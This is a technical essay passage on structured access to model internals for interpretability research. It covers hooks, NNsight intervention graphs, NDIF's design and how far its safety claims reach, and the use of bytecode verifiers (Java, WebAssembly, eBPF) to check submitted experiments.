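Most researchers run models in PyTorch, a Python library that builds a network out of modules, such as a layer or a single matrix multiplication. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls just before or just after a chosen module runs. The module that reads the three neurons is the down projection, a matrix that brings the wide middle stage of the feed-forward network back to the width of the residual stream. A hook can overwrite them on the way in:

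```python
def set_neurons(module, inputs):
    inputs[0][:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10

projection = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
handle = projection.register_forward_pre_hook(set_neurons)
scores = model(**tokens).logits
handle.remove()
```

The `-1` selects the last token. The function changes three numbers, and the model continues running with the new values. But a hook is ordinary Python, so the same function could also delete files or copy the module's weights to another machine. If the researcher forgets the last line, the hook stays in place and alters every later run.

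A declarative configuration only states what to change and how, and a library does the rest. pyvene's *NDIF Integration* shows the format that pyvene, a library from Stanford, uses for this: a dictionary that names a component and an intervention. The three-neuron example would look roughly like this:

```python
{"component": "model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input",
 "intervention": SetNeurons([394, 5490, 8929], value=10, token=-1)}
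```

`SetNeurons` is a made-up name for an intervention that the researcher would have to supply. If a server instead offered a fixed set of interventions, it could check a request by looking up the component in one list and the intervention in another, but researchers could run only the interventions in that set. If researchers can add their own interventions in Python, the developer has to check arbitrary code again, as with a hook.

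An intervention graph is more flexible than a menu and easier to inspect than a hook. It is a list of operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers, together with the connections between them. NNsight, a Python library from a team at Northeastern University, built such graphs from code that looks like PyTorch:

```python
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    projection = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
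    projection.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    scores = model.output.save()
```

In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, these lines did not touch the model when Python reached them. Asking for `projection.input` returned a proxy, a stand-in for a value that did not exist yet, and each operation on a proxy added a node to the graph. In simplified form, the finished graph for this example has three nodes:

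| Node | Operation | Input | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | The vector entering the down projection | Node 2 |
| 2 | Set entries 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last token | Node 1 | The down projection |
| 3 | Save | The model's final scores | The researcher |

NNsight stored the graph as JSON, a text format for structured data, so a server could read the whole experiment without running it. The graph includes every place the experiment reads or writes and every value it sends back. PyTorch can also work out the size of each result in advance, using placeholder tensors that have a shape but no contents.

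A size check would flag the saved scores in this example because they cover every word in the vocabulary at every token. For this prompt, that is about 640,000 numbers, or 1.3 MB at two bytes each. The researcher uses them only to find the highest-scoring next word. Moving one line of code into the block would make the program pick that word before saving and return a single number.

### The formal definition

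Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues adapt their definition from Theano, an early deep-learning library. They treat the model's own computation as a graph

C = (V, A, E)

V is the set of values the model computes and A is the set of operations that compute them. E is the set of edges. Each edge runs from a value to an operation that uses it, or from an operation to the value it produces:

E ⊆ (V × A) ∪ (A × V)

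An operation can take several values but produces only one. Each value comes from a single operation and can be used by several others. The graph has no cycles, so there is always an order in which the model can carry out the operations.

The researcher's edit is a second graph of the same kind, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two sets of edges join it to the model:

read edges: G ⊆ V × A′

write edges: S ⊆ V′ × A

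A read edge, which the paper calls a getter, passes one of the model's values to one of the researcher's operations. A write edge, or setter, passes one of the researcher's values to one of the model's operations. In the three-neuron example, let a be the down projection and v the vector that enters it. The researcher's operation a′ reads v and produces the altered vector v′. The read edge is (v, a′) and the write edge is (v′, a), so the projection works on v′ instead of v.

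A write edge ends at an operation, so it can change what one component receives while others still get the original value. Path patching requires this. In the toy model, a write edge to the layer alone gives the layer the stream for "dog", while the direct route keeps the stream for "cat".

An experiment can also include an impossible step, such as feeding the model's final scores into layer 16, which has to run before the scores exist. The paper rules this out by requiring that, for every read edge (v, a′) and write edge (v′, a) in an edit, no path leads from a to v or from v′ to a′, so an edit can't read anything that depends on what it writes. Saving the final scores in the three-neuron example is still allowed, because the saving node writes nothing back into the model.

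Two edits can each pass this test and still form a loop together. Suppose one edit copies the output of attention head A into the input of head B, and another copies the output of B into the input of A. The heads are in the same layer and normally run in parallel, so either edit works alone, but with both in place, each head needs the other's output before it can run. A checker therefore must check the whole joined graph for loops. This is fast, because the running time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes and edges.

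The same scheme works for patching between prompts if the program runs both prompts as one batch. In another of the paper's examples, the batch contains "The Louvre is located in the city of" and the same sentence about the Colosseum. The program copies the output of layer 5 at the last token of "Colosseum" to the last token of "Louvre", without the activation having to leave the server. The model's answer for the Louvre then changes from "Paris" to "Rome".

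### How a request reaches a shared model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the graph format mainly so that researchers could share expensive hardware. They surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%. Much better open models were available, but many laboratories could not run them. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. Their service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), keeps large open models loaded and runs other people's experiments on them.

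In the system that the paper describes, a request went through these steps:

1. NNsight loaded an empty version of the model on the researcher's computer, with the name and shape of every module but no weights.
2. The researcher's code produced a graph, and NNsight sent it to NDIF as JSON.
3. NDIF put the request in a queue for the chosen model. A very large model is split across several GPUs, and each of them received the whole graph.
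4. The model ran. Whenever it reached a module that the graph read or changed, NDIF carried out the operations that depended on that module. If the activation was spread over several GPUs, the software first put the pieces together and afterwards split the result up again.
5. NDIF stored the saved values and notified the researcher's computer, which downloaded them.

NNsight still used hooks to connect the graph to the model, but it attached and removed them itself, so a researcher could no longer affect the next person's run by forgetting to remove them.

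The empty model contains no weights, but it lists every layer and the size of every matrix, so sharing it would be a problem for a developer with a secret architecture. Newer versions of the library can also print the code inside a module, so that researchers can reach operations such as the calculation of attention patterns. To hide its architecture, a company would need to publish invented names for a limited set of hook points and tell researchers only the sizes they need.

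### Speed

Using a graph costs almost no speed. On Llama-3.1-8B, patching a batch of 32 prompts took 0.34 seconds with NNsight on the researchers' own machine, and between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds with three other libraries, including pyvene. The paper also compared a local cluster with NDIF, using the same patching experiment:

| Model | Loading, cluster | Loading, NDIF | Patching, cluster | Patching, NDIF |
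|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 0.6 s | 0.1 s | 0.02 s | 0.54 s |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 3.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.26 s | 0.55 s |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.89 s | 2.74 s |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.33 s | 1.00 s |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that remote execution improves runtime for models of 3 billion parameters or more. Their figures support this only if runtime includes loading the model. Patching was slower on NDIF at every size they tested, usually by a third to two thirds of a second, because the request traveled over the network. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a researcher using NDIF saves about 43 seconds by not loading the model but loses about 0.4 seconds on each batch, so after roughly 110 batches, using their own cluster takes less time overall. NDIF is a big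 help to researchers who don't have a cluster or who run only a few quick tests, but it doesn't speed up a long series of experiments for those who have one.

The waiting time also grew with the number of users, because NDIF ran requests one at a time. When the team simulated up to 100 people sending requests to Llama-3.1-8B at once, the median response time rose roughly linearly with the number of people. The team planned to combine several people's prompts in one batch and give each program only its own rows. That would be faster, but a mistake in dividing up the rows could give one researcher the activations from another's prompt.

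Petals, another system for sharing large models, runs none of the researcher's code on its servers. Volunteers each host some of a model's layers, and the researcher's computer sends activations through them. To intervene, the researcher has to download the activations at the chosen layer, change them, and upload them. If the residual stream has 10,000 numbers per token, the activations for 32 prompts of 15 tokens take up 9.6 MB. At 60 MB per second, the network speed in the paper's tests, moving them would take about a sixth of a second each way. Petals was about as fast as NDIF at ordinary inference but much slower at patching.

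Petals has to send out the full activations even when the researcher wants only one number, while NDIF can calculate that number on the server and return nothing else. If the model were secret, the extra traffic would expose its activations as well as slow the experiment down.

### What NDIF's safety claims cover

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that NDIF lets several users share a model safely because interventions never permanently change the model, users work with a copy of the parameters instead of the originals, and only people whom the model's provider has authorised can use it.

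The first two protect the model from damage. If a researcher overwrites a weight in a copy, everyone else still gets the original model. But the copy contains the same weights, so using one does not help keep them secret. The paper also says that users cannot access parameters directly, but this would not do much to keep them secret either. The page for the November 2026 release of NDIF's *nnsight* library shows how to run an activation through the output layer at any point to get a logit lens, which can reveal the output matrix if it returns every score. The same method works on other modules. In the toy model, sending (1, 0) through the layer returns (1, −1), the first column of the layer's matrix.

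An ordinary experiment can reveal nearly as much. One of the paper's examples uses NDIF to train a linear probe that predicts the output of layer 1 of Llama 3.1 405B from the output of layer 0, then reports the probe's coefficients. The probe only roughly approximates the layer, because a real layer isn't linear. In the toy model, where the layer is linear, the same training on "cat" and "dog" would recover the layer's matrix exactly.

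The authorisation argument relies on software that the researcher controls. According to the paper, researchers must download the empty model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, before they can submit a request through NNsight, and the provider decides who can download it. Someone who wrote the request's JSON by hand could skip the download, so the server would need to check permissions too.

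None of this is a flaw in what NDIF set out to do, since users can download the weights of the models it hosts, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Anyone can register for a free key, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. The paper acknowledges that NDIF gives no access to proprietary models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but argues that companies could adopt the approach while keeping their parameters secret.

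The graph gives a developer a good place to put restrictions, but the paper's version has few. NNsight supported all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations, along with gradients, changes to weights and whole training loops, because the team wanted researchers to be able to do anything they could do with hooks on their own machines. A company could shorten the list of operations, remove hook points that are too revealing, and limit how many values a program may save. Each rule is easy to enforce on a graph, because every operation, read, write and saved value has its own node, but it is much harder to decide which rules would keep the weights secret.

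### From graphs to ordinary Python

NNsight has since dropped the format that would make those rules easy to enforce. Since version 0.5, it has run researchers' code as Python instead of turning it into a graph of tensor operations. The project had reached version 0.5.6 by September 29, 2025, according to NDIF's *Releases* (2026), and users of version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, are still told to write "ordinary Python".

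The three-neuron example looks almost the same in the new version, but the software handles it differently. According to the package page for version 0.6.2 of NDIF's *nnsight*, the library captures the code in the block and runs it in a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the same program. When the code requests a module's output, the thread waits until the model reaches that module, then receives the real tensor, not a proxy. The model pauses until the thread requests another value or finishes.

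This makes some experiments much easier to write. Suppose a researcher has a probe w and a steering vector v, and wants to steer only when the probe's score is high:

```python
with model.generate("Tell me a story.", max_new_tokens=50) as tracer:
    for step in tracer.iter[:50]:
        h = model.model.layers[16].output
        if h[0, -1] @ w > 3:
            h[:, -1] += v
    story = tracer.result.save()
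```

A plain `if` could not work on a proxy because the number it tested did not exist until the graph ran. NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide* notes that ordinary conditions, loops and print statements work with real tensors. Several runs can also share values within one request. In one of the guide's examples, the program stores an activation from "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of", patches it into the same sentence about Shaquille O'Neal, and returns only the predicted words.

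The new format is flexible but much harder to check in advance. A program can calculate a layer number from one activation and then read that layer, so nobody can list everything it will read without knowing what the model will compute. Mistakes in the order of reads also now appear only during the run. In a graph, the researcher could mention layer 5 before layer 2 and the software would sort out the order, but in a thread, the run fails if the code asks for layer 2 after layer 5, because the model has already passed layer 2.

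Data can also leave the server in more ways. The server still returns saved values to the researcher, but it also returns anything the program prints. A developer who limited only the size of saved results would miss an activation that the program printed one number at a time. NNsight can also pause a remote run, send values to a function on the researcher's computer, and continue with the result. This is useful if the function needs a file or library that the server doesn't have, but it brings back the traffic that made Petals slow.

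In January 2026, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) also changed NNsight to send experiments to the server as source code instead of compiled Python instructions, so the researcher's computer and the server can now run different versions of Python. The new method uses cloudpickle, a library that packs up Python functions and objects so that another machine can rebuild them. Researchers can also send their own modules along with an experiment. Cloudpickle does not make hostile code safe, and unpacking the bundle can itself run code.

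NDIF's technical documentation includes a "Python Module Whitelist" among the rules for remote execution. A module whitelist limits which libraries a program may load, so it can block the usual ways to open files or contact other machines. It is useful against careless code but weak against an attacker, because a Python program can often reach forbidden functions through objects it already has access to.

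This may well be a good tradeoff for NDIF. Its users mostly want to run experiments on public models without learning a new notation, and a leak of Llama's weights would harm nobody. For a developer who needs to keep weights secret, the graph in the 2024 paper would be a better starting point than the current library.

### Where the researcher's code runs

Anthropic's internal research system, Garcon, made the opposite choice to the early NNsight. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it as letting Anthropic's researchers attach hooks to large models on a remote cluster by running arbitrary code. Because one person's code could interfere with another's, each user needed a separate copy of the model. Separate copies are expensive, but they protect users from each other's code, even if it is badly written. They do not keep the weights secret, because the code runs alongside them. Anthropic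 could accept this for its own staff, whom it had other reasons to trust.

The paper used Garcon to show why NNsight needed a graph, since letting users run arbitrary code made sharing a model unsafe. NNsight now also runs researchers' Python, so the same objection applies unless something else keeps their programs apart. One way to do this without loading the model again for every user would be to run each experiment in a separate process that can access only that experiment's activations.

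Tinker is at the other extreme. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab launched it in October 2025 as a service for fine-tuning open models. At launch, it had four main functions: `forward_backward` computes gradients from the user's training examples, `optim_step` uses them to update the model, `sample` generates text, and `save_state` stores progress. The updates go into a small set of added weights, which lets many users share one underlying model while training their own versions. The user writes the training loop in Python, but the loop runs on the user's own computer and sends only data and settings to the server.

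| System | What the researcher sends | Where the researcher's code runs | How users share the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcon | Arbitrary code | Next to the model | Each has a separate copy |
| NNsight, 2024 paper | A graph of tensor operations | Next to the model | One request after another |
| NNsight since 0.5 | Python code | Next to the model | Through a queue |
| Petals | Activations | On the researcher's computer | Each server handles many users |
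| Tinker | Training examples and settings | On the researcher's computer | Many sets of added weights on one model |

With Tinker's design, no outside code runs on the machines that hold the weights, so the company doesn't have to check anyone's code, only that each call contains valid data. But the four functions can't read or change an activation. An auditor could use them to find out whether a little retraining brings back dangerous abilities, which Casper and colleagues considered an important test, but could not use them to set three neurons to 10.

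A developer could add functions for studying a model's internals, such as one that returns the residual stream at a chosen layer and another that adds a vector to it. Some researchers think these two operations would cover most interpretability work. But if the researcher's code runs on the researcher's own computer, every activation it uses has to be sent there. Patching activations from one prompt into another would send out thousands of numbers, while a program running next to the model could do the same job and return a single score.

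The server could avoid this by keeping the activation and returning only a label for it, such as "activation 17". The researcher could then ask the server to subtract activation 17 from activation 18 and add the difference to the stream at layer 16. Each call would still be simple to check, and the activations would stay on the server. But with enough such calls, the researcher is writing an intervention graph one node at a time, and the developer again has to decide which operations to allow and which results to release.

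## Checking code before it runs: verified bytecode

A verifier is a program that inspects submitted code before it runs and rejects whatever it cannot show to be safe. Most verifiers work on bytecode, a list of simple instructions that a compiler produces from source code. Another program then interprets the bytecode or turns it into machine code. Bytecode is easier to check than Python because it has a fixed set of instructions and each one does a small, well-defined thing. Web browsers and the Linux kernel have long used verifiers on untrusted code, and a developer could apply the same methods to interpretability experiments.

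### What a verifier proves

A verifier tries to prove that certain errors can never occur, whatever input the program receives. It can't try every input, so it runs the program on descriptions of values, such as "an integer" or "a number between 0 and 4,095", instead of the values themselves. If an instruction is safe for every value that fits the description, it is safe for any value it receives when the program actually runs.

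For example, the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B is 4,096 numbers wide at each token. Suppose a program finds the position of the largest number in this vector h and calls the position i. Positions count from 0, so the verifier can work out the following:

i is between 0 and 4,095, so h[i] is safe

i + 1 is between 1 and 4,096, so h[i + 1] may not be safe

The last valid position is 4,095, so i + 1 falls past the end of h when i is 4,095. This is only one of the 4,096 possible values of i, but the verifier rejects the program because the memory just past the end of h could hold a weight or part of another user's activations. The researcher can fix the program by testing whether i is less than 4,095 before adding one. After that test, i + 1 is at most 4,095.

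Verifiers also reject some safe programs. If the program uses i − i as a position, that position is always 0. But a verifier that records only ranges subtracts the largest possible value from the smallest, and the smallest from the largest, so it gets a range from −4,095 to 4,095 and rejects the program. Recording more information would fix this case, but no verifier for a general-purpose language can accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one. Designers tolerate wrong rejections because they only waste a programmer's time, whereas a wrong acceptance could let a program take over the machine.

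Verification doesn't show that the experiment makes sense or that its result keeps the weights secret. A verifier proves only the properties its designers chose, and designers have made different choices about cases like h[i + 1].

### Java: checking types

Java's designers wanted browsers to run small downloaded programs without asking the user first. Leroy (2003), in *Java bytecode verification*, reviewed the methods that make this possible. The Java virtual machine, which runs the bytecode, keeps intermediate results on a stack and longer-lived values in numbered registers. Before running a piece of code, the verifier checks that:

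- every instruction receives the types of value it expects
- no instruction takes a value from an empty stack or adds one to a full stack
- execution never leaves the code or lands in the middle of an instruction
- the program writes to a register before reading it
- the program initialises each new object before using it

One of Leroy's examples computes a factorial. Its loop multiplies a running result in register 1 by a counter in register 0, and the verifier follows the types like this:

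| Instruction | Effect | Types on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `iload_1` | Copies register 1 to the stack | integer |
| `iload_0` | Copies register 0 to the stack | integer, integer |
| `imul` | Replaces the top two values with their product | integer |
| `istore_1` | Moves the top value to register 1 | none |

If register 0 held a reference to an object, the verifier would reject the code at `iload_0`, which loads only integers. The same rules stop a program from using a made-up integer as a reference to an object the program was never given.

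When two branches meet, the verifier finds the most specific type that covers the values from both. If one branch leaves an integer in a register and the other leaves an object, no useful type covers both, so the program can't read that register again until it writes a new value there. For a loop, the verifier repeats the analysis until the types stop changing. This always ends, however many times the loop itself will run, because the types can only become more general, and only a limited number of times.

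The verifier accepts h[i + 1] because i and i + 1 are both integers. The virtual machine checks permissions and array positions while the program runs, and stops it with an error if a position is out of range. A verified program may still loop forever, so a developer who relied on this method would also need a timer.

Even checking types is easy to get wrong. Coglio (2003), in *Improving the official specification of Java bytecode verification*, warned that gaps in the official description could lead programmers to write insecure verifiers. Klein and Nipkow (2003), in *Verified Bytecode Verifiers*, used Isabelle/HOL, software that checks mathematical proofs, to prove a working verifier correct for a large subset of the Java virtual machine.

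### WebAssembly: one pass and a separate memory

WebAssembly is a newer bytecode for running fast code on web pages, much of it compiled from C and C++. *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Haas, Rossberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the design, which came from engineers at the four main browser makers.

Java bytecode can jump to any instruction in the same method, so the Java verifier may have to analyse a loop more than once. WebAssembly restricts control flow to nested blocks, loops and conditionals, each with declared types for the values it takes and leaves behind. The verifier checks the contents of each against those types, so it needs only one pass. Browsers checked between 75 and 150 MiB of code per second on one processor thread. At that speed, checking a 10 KB experiment would take less than a fifth of a millisecond.

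The guarantee depends on two properties. Preservation means that each step of a correctly typed program leads to another correctly typed state. Progress means that such a program has finished, has stopped with an error called a trap, or can take another step. Together they rule out undefined behaviour, meaning behaviour that the language's rules don't describe. A correctly typed program can still loop forever, as in Java.

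A WebAssembly program stores most of its data in one large array of bytes, separate from its code and from the browser's own data. Every access to this memory must fall inside the array. Checking this often takes no extra time, because the processor can do it. An address and the fixed offset added to it are 32 bits each, so their sum can't exceed 8 GiB. The browser reserves 8 GiB of addresses and marks the unused ones as inaccessible, and the processor blocks any attempt to use them.

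This protects everything outside the array, but it doesn't protect the vectors inside the array from each other. If a second vector directly follows h, then h[4096] is the first number of that vector, and WebAssembly returns it without an error. A developer who ran experiments this way should give each program its own memory and copy in only the activations that the program is allowed to read.

Watt (2018), in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, checked the soundness argument by writing it out in about 11,000 lines of Isabelle. This uncovered several errors in the draft specification, some of which made the original type system unsound. A trap could get stuck before it ended the program. A return instruction could pass the check even when outside any function. The draft's rules for host functions, which the browser provides for programs to call, were so weak that a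 function could obey them and still crash a correctly typed program. All of these errors were fixed in the specification. Watt also wrote a type checker and proved that it accepts exactly the programs the rules allow.

The proof takes the arithmetic and the behaviour of host functions as given, so a host function that reads outside its own memory would still be dangerous. The proof also doesn't cover the code that reads the binary file or prepares the program to run.

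### eBPF: tracking ranges

Linux's eBPF system lets users load small programs into the running kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic or record what the machine is doing. A bad memory access in the kernel can crash the machine or give an attacker control of it. The eBPF verifier therefore has to prove that each access is in range before the program runs.

The verifier starts at the first instruction and follows every possible path. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page, it records whether each register holds a pointer or an ordinary number, the smallest and largest values the number could have, and which of its bits are known. For example, a byte from a network packet is between 0 and 255. If the program multiplies it by 14, the result is between 0 and 3,570 and its last bit must be 0, because 14 is even.

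Comparisons narrow the range. If a program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the verifier records a minimum of 9 on the branch where the test is true and a maximum of 8 on the other. A programmer can therefore get the verifier to accept h[i + 1] by adding the test described earlier, and the kernel doesn't have to add its own check.

Following every path would soon take too long, because each branch can double the number of paths. The verifier therefore skips any state that an earlier one covers. If it has already accepted an instruction for every i from 0 to 4,095, it doesn't need to check that instruction again for i between 10 and 20.

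The verifier also sets fixed limits. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, a program from a user without special privileges can have at most 4,096 instructions, and the verifier stops after exploring a million. Each program has 512 bytes of stack and can call only the kernel functions listed for its type, so a tracing program and a packet filter get different lists. A developer might similarly offer auditors and academics different sets of hook points.

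For years, the verifier rejected all loops. Starovoitov (2019), in the kernel patch *bpf*, introduced bounded loops by having the verifier simulate every iteration. They arrived in Linux 5.3, according to *Did you know?* (2023), a short guide to eBPF's size limits. A loop with ten instructions that runs 1,000 times uses 10,000 of the million instructions the verifier will simulate. Nesting it inside another loop that runs 1,000 times brings the total to ten million, so the verifier rejects the program even though a modern processor could finish it in a fraction of a second.

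Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, proposed calculating the range of a loop counter from a formula instead:

value after k iterations = starting value + k × step

If a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 1 until it reaches 1,000, it is between 0 and 999 at the start of each iteration and between 1 and 1,000 after the addition. Using these ranges, the verifier can finish after two visits to the loop instead of 1,000. In early tests on about 6,700 programs, the verifier had previously needed to check more than 10,000 instructions for 382 of them, and the new method more than halved the work for 89 of those. But it also made the verifier reject 38 programs that it had accepted before. Some of the trouble came from loops in which one value followed the formula and another didn't, which could make the verifier explore a separate exit for every iteration.

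### Proof-carrying code: the submitter does the work

The eBPF verifier has to work out for itself why a program is safe. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, proposed leaving this to the person who submits the program:

1. The host publishes a safety policy, such as "a program may read h[j] only if j is between 0 and 4,095".
2. The submitter's software combines the program and the policy into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program follows the policy.
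3. The submitter proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
4. The host works out the formula again from the program it received, and checks that the proof is valid for it.

For h[i + 1] with the added test, the formula would be roughly

if 0 ≤ i ≤ 4,095 and i < 4,095, then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ 4,095

which takes only a line or two to prove. For a loop, the submitter also has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true every time the loop starts again. If someone changes the program on the way, the formula usually changes with it and the old proof fails. If the proof still works, the changed program is safe as well.

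Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried the method on network packet filters written by hand in machine-level code. Checking a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and happened only once. The filters then ran without further checks and were faster than filters made with the other safe methods in the comparison.

Producing the proofs was the main practical difficulty, and it is probably why a developer would hesitate to require them from ordinary researchers. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the host doesn't have to trust whoever found it. An AI agent could write both the programs and the proofs. The host still has to trust its own policy, the software that builds the formula, and the proof checker. If the policy doesn't limit how much data a program may return, a program with a valid proof could still return too much.

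### How verifiers have failed

Range tracking requires a lot of detailed arithmetic, and mistakes in it have let programs break out of eBPF's restrictions. *CVE-2020-8835* (Beattie, March 2020) announced a flaw that Manfred Paul had demonstrated at the hacking contest Pwn2Own. The verifier calculated the wrong limits for some 32-bit operations, so a program it accepted could read and write outside its own memory.

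A year later, Paul found another flaw. Cascardo (2021) reported in *CVE-2021-3490* that the verifier failed to update its 32-bit limits after the bitwise operations AND, OR and XOR. According to NIST's *CVE-2021-3490* entry in the US database of security flaws, an attacker could use this to run arbitrary code in the kernel.

A small error of this kind is enough because a program can multiply it. Suppose the verifier records that x is always 0 when it can in fact be 1. It then calculates that 5,000x is also 0 and accepts h[5000x]. When x is 1, the program reads far beyond the end of h, and an attacker can choose where by changing the multiplier.

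Both flaws came from attempts to improve the verifier. The change that caused the 2020 flaw was meant to "provide better register bounds", and two of the three faulty operations in the 2021 flaw came from code added in Linux 5.7 to track 32-bit limits. More precise tracking allows more safe programs to run, but each added rule can introduce a mistake.

One response was to stop relying on the verifier to protect against untrusted users. Beattie noted that ordinary users could reach the faulty code unless an administrator had changed a setting. In *Bug 1959556 (CVE-2021-3490)*, Sampaio (2021) recorded for the software company Red Hat that only privileged users had access by default. Linux 5.16 made this the kernel's own default too, partly because of attacks that exploit how processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed. A model developer can't use the same solution, because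 a restricted language is meant to run programs from people outside the company.

Other responses try to make the verifier more reliable. Gershuni and colleagues (2019) built PREVAIL, an alternative eBPF verifier that merges paths where they meet, as Java's verifier does, and tracks the differences between pairs of values. It can handle loops without simulating each iteration. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2023) built Agni, which translates the kernel's range-tracking code into logical formulas and tests whether the calculated limits always contain the true value. Agni found previously unknown bugs in older kernels and proved the range tracking correct in the newest version they examined, though range tracking is only one part of the verifier. Sun and Su (2025), in *Prove It to the Kernel*, revived proof-carrying code for cases where the kernel's limits are too loose. Software outside the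 kernel finds a proof of tighter limits, and the kernel only has to check it.

### An illustrative verifier for tensor programs

A verifier for interpretability experiments could be much simpler than eBPF's. The one below is an illustration, not an existing system. Its programs consist of operations on tensors, and a program has to pass seven checks:

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Operations | Every opcode, or instruction name, is on a short list |
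| Hook points | The program reads and writes only at permitted places |
| Shapes and types | Tensors fit together, and every position is in range |
| Forward order | The program uses hook points in the order the model reaches them |
| Compute | At most 100 million units, one for each number an instruction copies, calculates or compares |
| Memory | At most 64 MB, counting every intermediate result |
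| Output | At most 64 bytes |

The three-neuron experiment on Llama-3.1-8B needs seven instructions. The prompt has five tokens, including the beginning-of-text marker, so the last token is number 4, counting from 0.

```text
0  r0 = READ   layers.16.down_proj.input
1  r1 = SET    r0, token 4, neurons [394, 5490, 8929], value 10
2       WRITE  layers.16.down_proj.input, r1
3  r2 = READ   final.scores
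4  r3 = ROW    r2, token 4
5  r4 = ARGMAX r3
6       SAVE   r4
```

`ARGMAX` finds the position of the highest score, which identifies the predicted word. The verifier goes through the list once, without running the model:

| Instruction | Shape of the result | Compute units | New memory, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, `READ` | 5 × 14,336 | 71,680 | 143,360 |
| 1, `SET` | 5 × 14,336 | 71,680 | 143,360 |
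| 2, `WRITE` | None | 71,680 | 0 |
| 3, `READ` | 5 × 128,256 | 641,280 | 1,282,560 |
| 4, `ROW` | 128,256 | 128,256 | 256,512 |
| 5, `ARGMAX` | One integer, 0 to 128,255 | 128,256 | 4 |
| 6, `SAVE` | None | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,112,833 | 1,825,796 |

All three neuron numbers are below 14,336, the new tensor has the shape that the down projection expects, and the model reaches layer 16 before it produces its final scores. The program stays far below the compute and memory limits and returns four bytes, so the verifier accepts it. Small changes lead to a rejection:

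| Change | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|
| Read `layers.16.down_proj.weight` | The weights are not a permitted hook point |
| Set the same neurons in the residual stream | The stream has 4,096 numbers, so 5,490 and 8,929 are out of range |
| Move the `WRITE` below instruction 3 | The model has already passed layer 16 |
| Save `r2` instead of `r4` | The output would be 1.28 MB |

The verifier can also put an upper limit on the cost of conditions and loops:

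cost(A, then B) = cost(A) + cost(B)

cost(if a test passes, A, otherwise B) = cost(test) + the larger of cost(A) and cost(B)

cost(repeat A n times) = n × cost(A)

Here n must be a fixed number in the program. If every tensor also has the same shape at the end of an iteration as at the start, the verifier needs to check the loop only once, however large n is.

The earlier experiment generates up to 50 tokens and steers only when a probe's score is above 3. For each new token, the program reads 4,096 numbers, multiplies them by the probe's coefficients, and makes one comparison. If the score is above 3, it also adds the steering vector and writes the result back, for a total of 16,385 units. The whole run therefore uses at most 819,250 units. The verifier can calculate this limit before the run, without knowing which tokens will be steered.

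Running the model takes far more computation than running either program. A common estimate is two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or about 80 billion for five tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model. The three-neuron program adds roughly 1/70,000 of that. A developer should therefore also limit how many prompts a request may run and how many tokens it may generate.

### Why tensor programs are easier to check

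A kernel program works with pointers, reads packets of unknown length, and has to release any resources it acquires from the kernel. The tensor program refers to whole arrays by name instead of using pointers, and the verifier can compute their shapes from the length of the prompt. Most experiments also have few branches. If every position is a constant, the verifier can check each one with a single comparison and doesn't need to track individual bits as eBPF's verifier does.

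Positions that the program calculates, such as h[i + 1], are the main exception. The designer could add range tracking for these, but it would be simpler to check them during the run. One comparison takes almost no time next to an operation on thousands of numbers, and leaving range tracking out of the verifier avoids the type of bug that Paul found twice. The drawback is that an experiment may stop halfway through with an error.

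Limiting the time and memory a program uses takes more care than in eBPF, where the number of instructions roughly indicates how long a program takes. A single tensor instruction can multiply each of the 128,256 word scores by every other, producing about 16.4 billion entries that take up 33 GB. The verifier must therefore calculate the size of every result, using integers that can't overflow. In 32-bit arithmetic, 65,536 × 65,536 comes out as 0, so a verifier that doesn't check for overflow could approve a huge tensor as if it took up no space.

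### What the verifier has to trust

A checker can approve an instruction even if the software that carries it out has a bug. On a graphics processor, a small program called a kernel carries out each operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Engineers usually write kernels in low-level languages and tune them for speed. If a kernel reads past the end of a tensor that has an unusual shape, a program can pass every check and still receive someone else's data.

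The kernels therefore belong to the trusted base, which is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. They have the same role as WebAssembly's host functions, which Watt had to assume behave correctly, and the functions that eBPF programs may call. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the verifier guarantees that eBPF programs pass valid arguments to these functions, but the Linux kernel's developers have to think through the safety of each function before they make it available.

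Some of the verifier's calculations also depend on the kernels. The table above lists the result of `ARGMAX` as a number between 0 and 128,255. A faulty operation can fill a row of scores with "not a number", the value that computers use for undefined results. If the `ARGMAX` kernel returned −1 for such a row, the verifier's range would be wrong, and a later instruction could use −1 as a position. Many kernels also need temporary memory beyond the size of their results, so total memory use can exceed what the verifier calculated.

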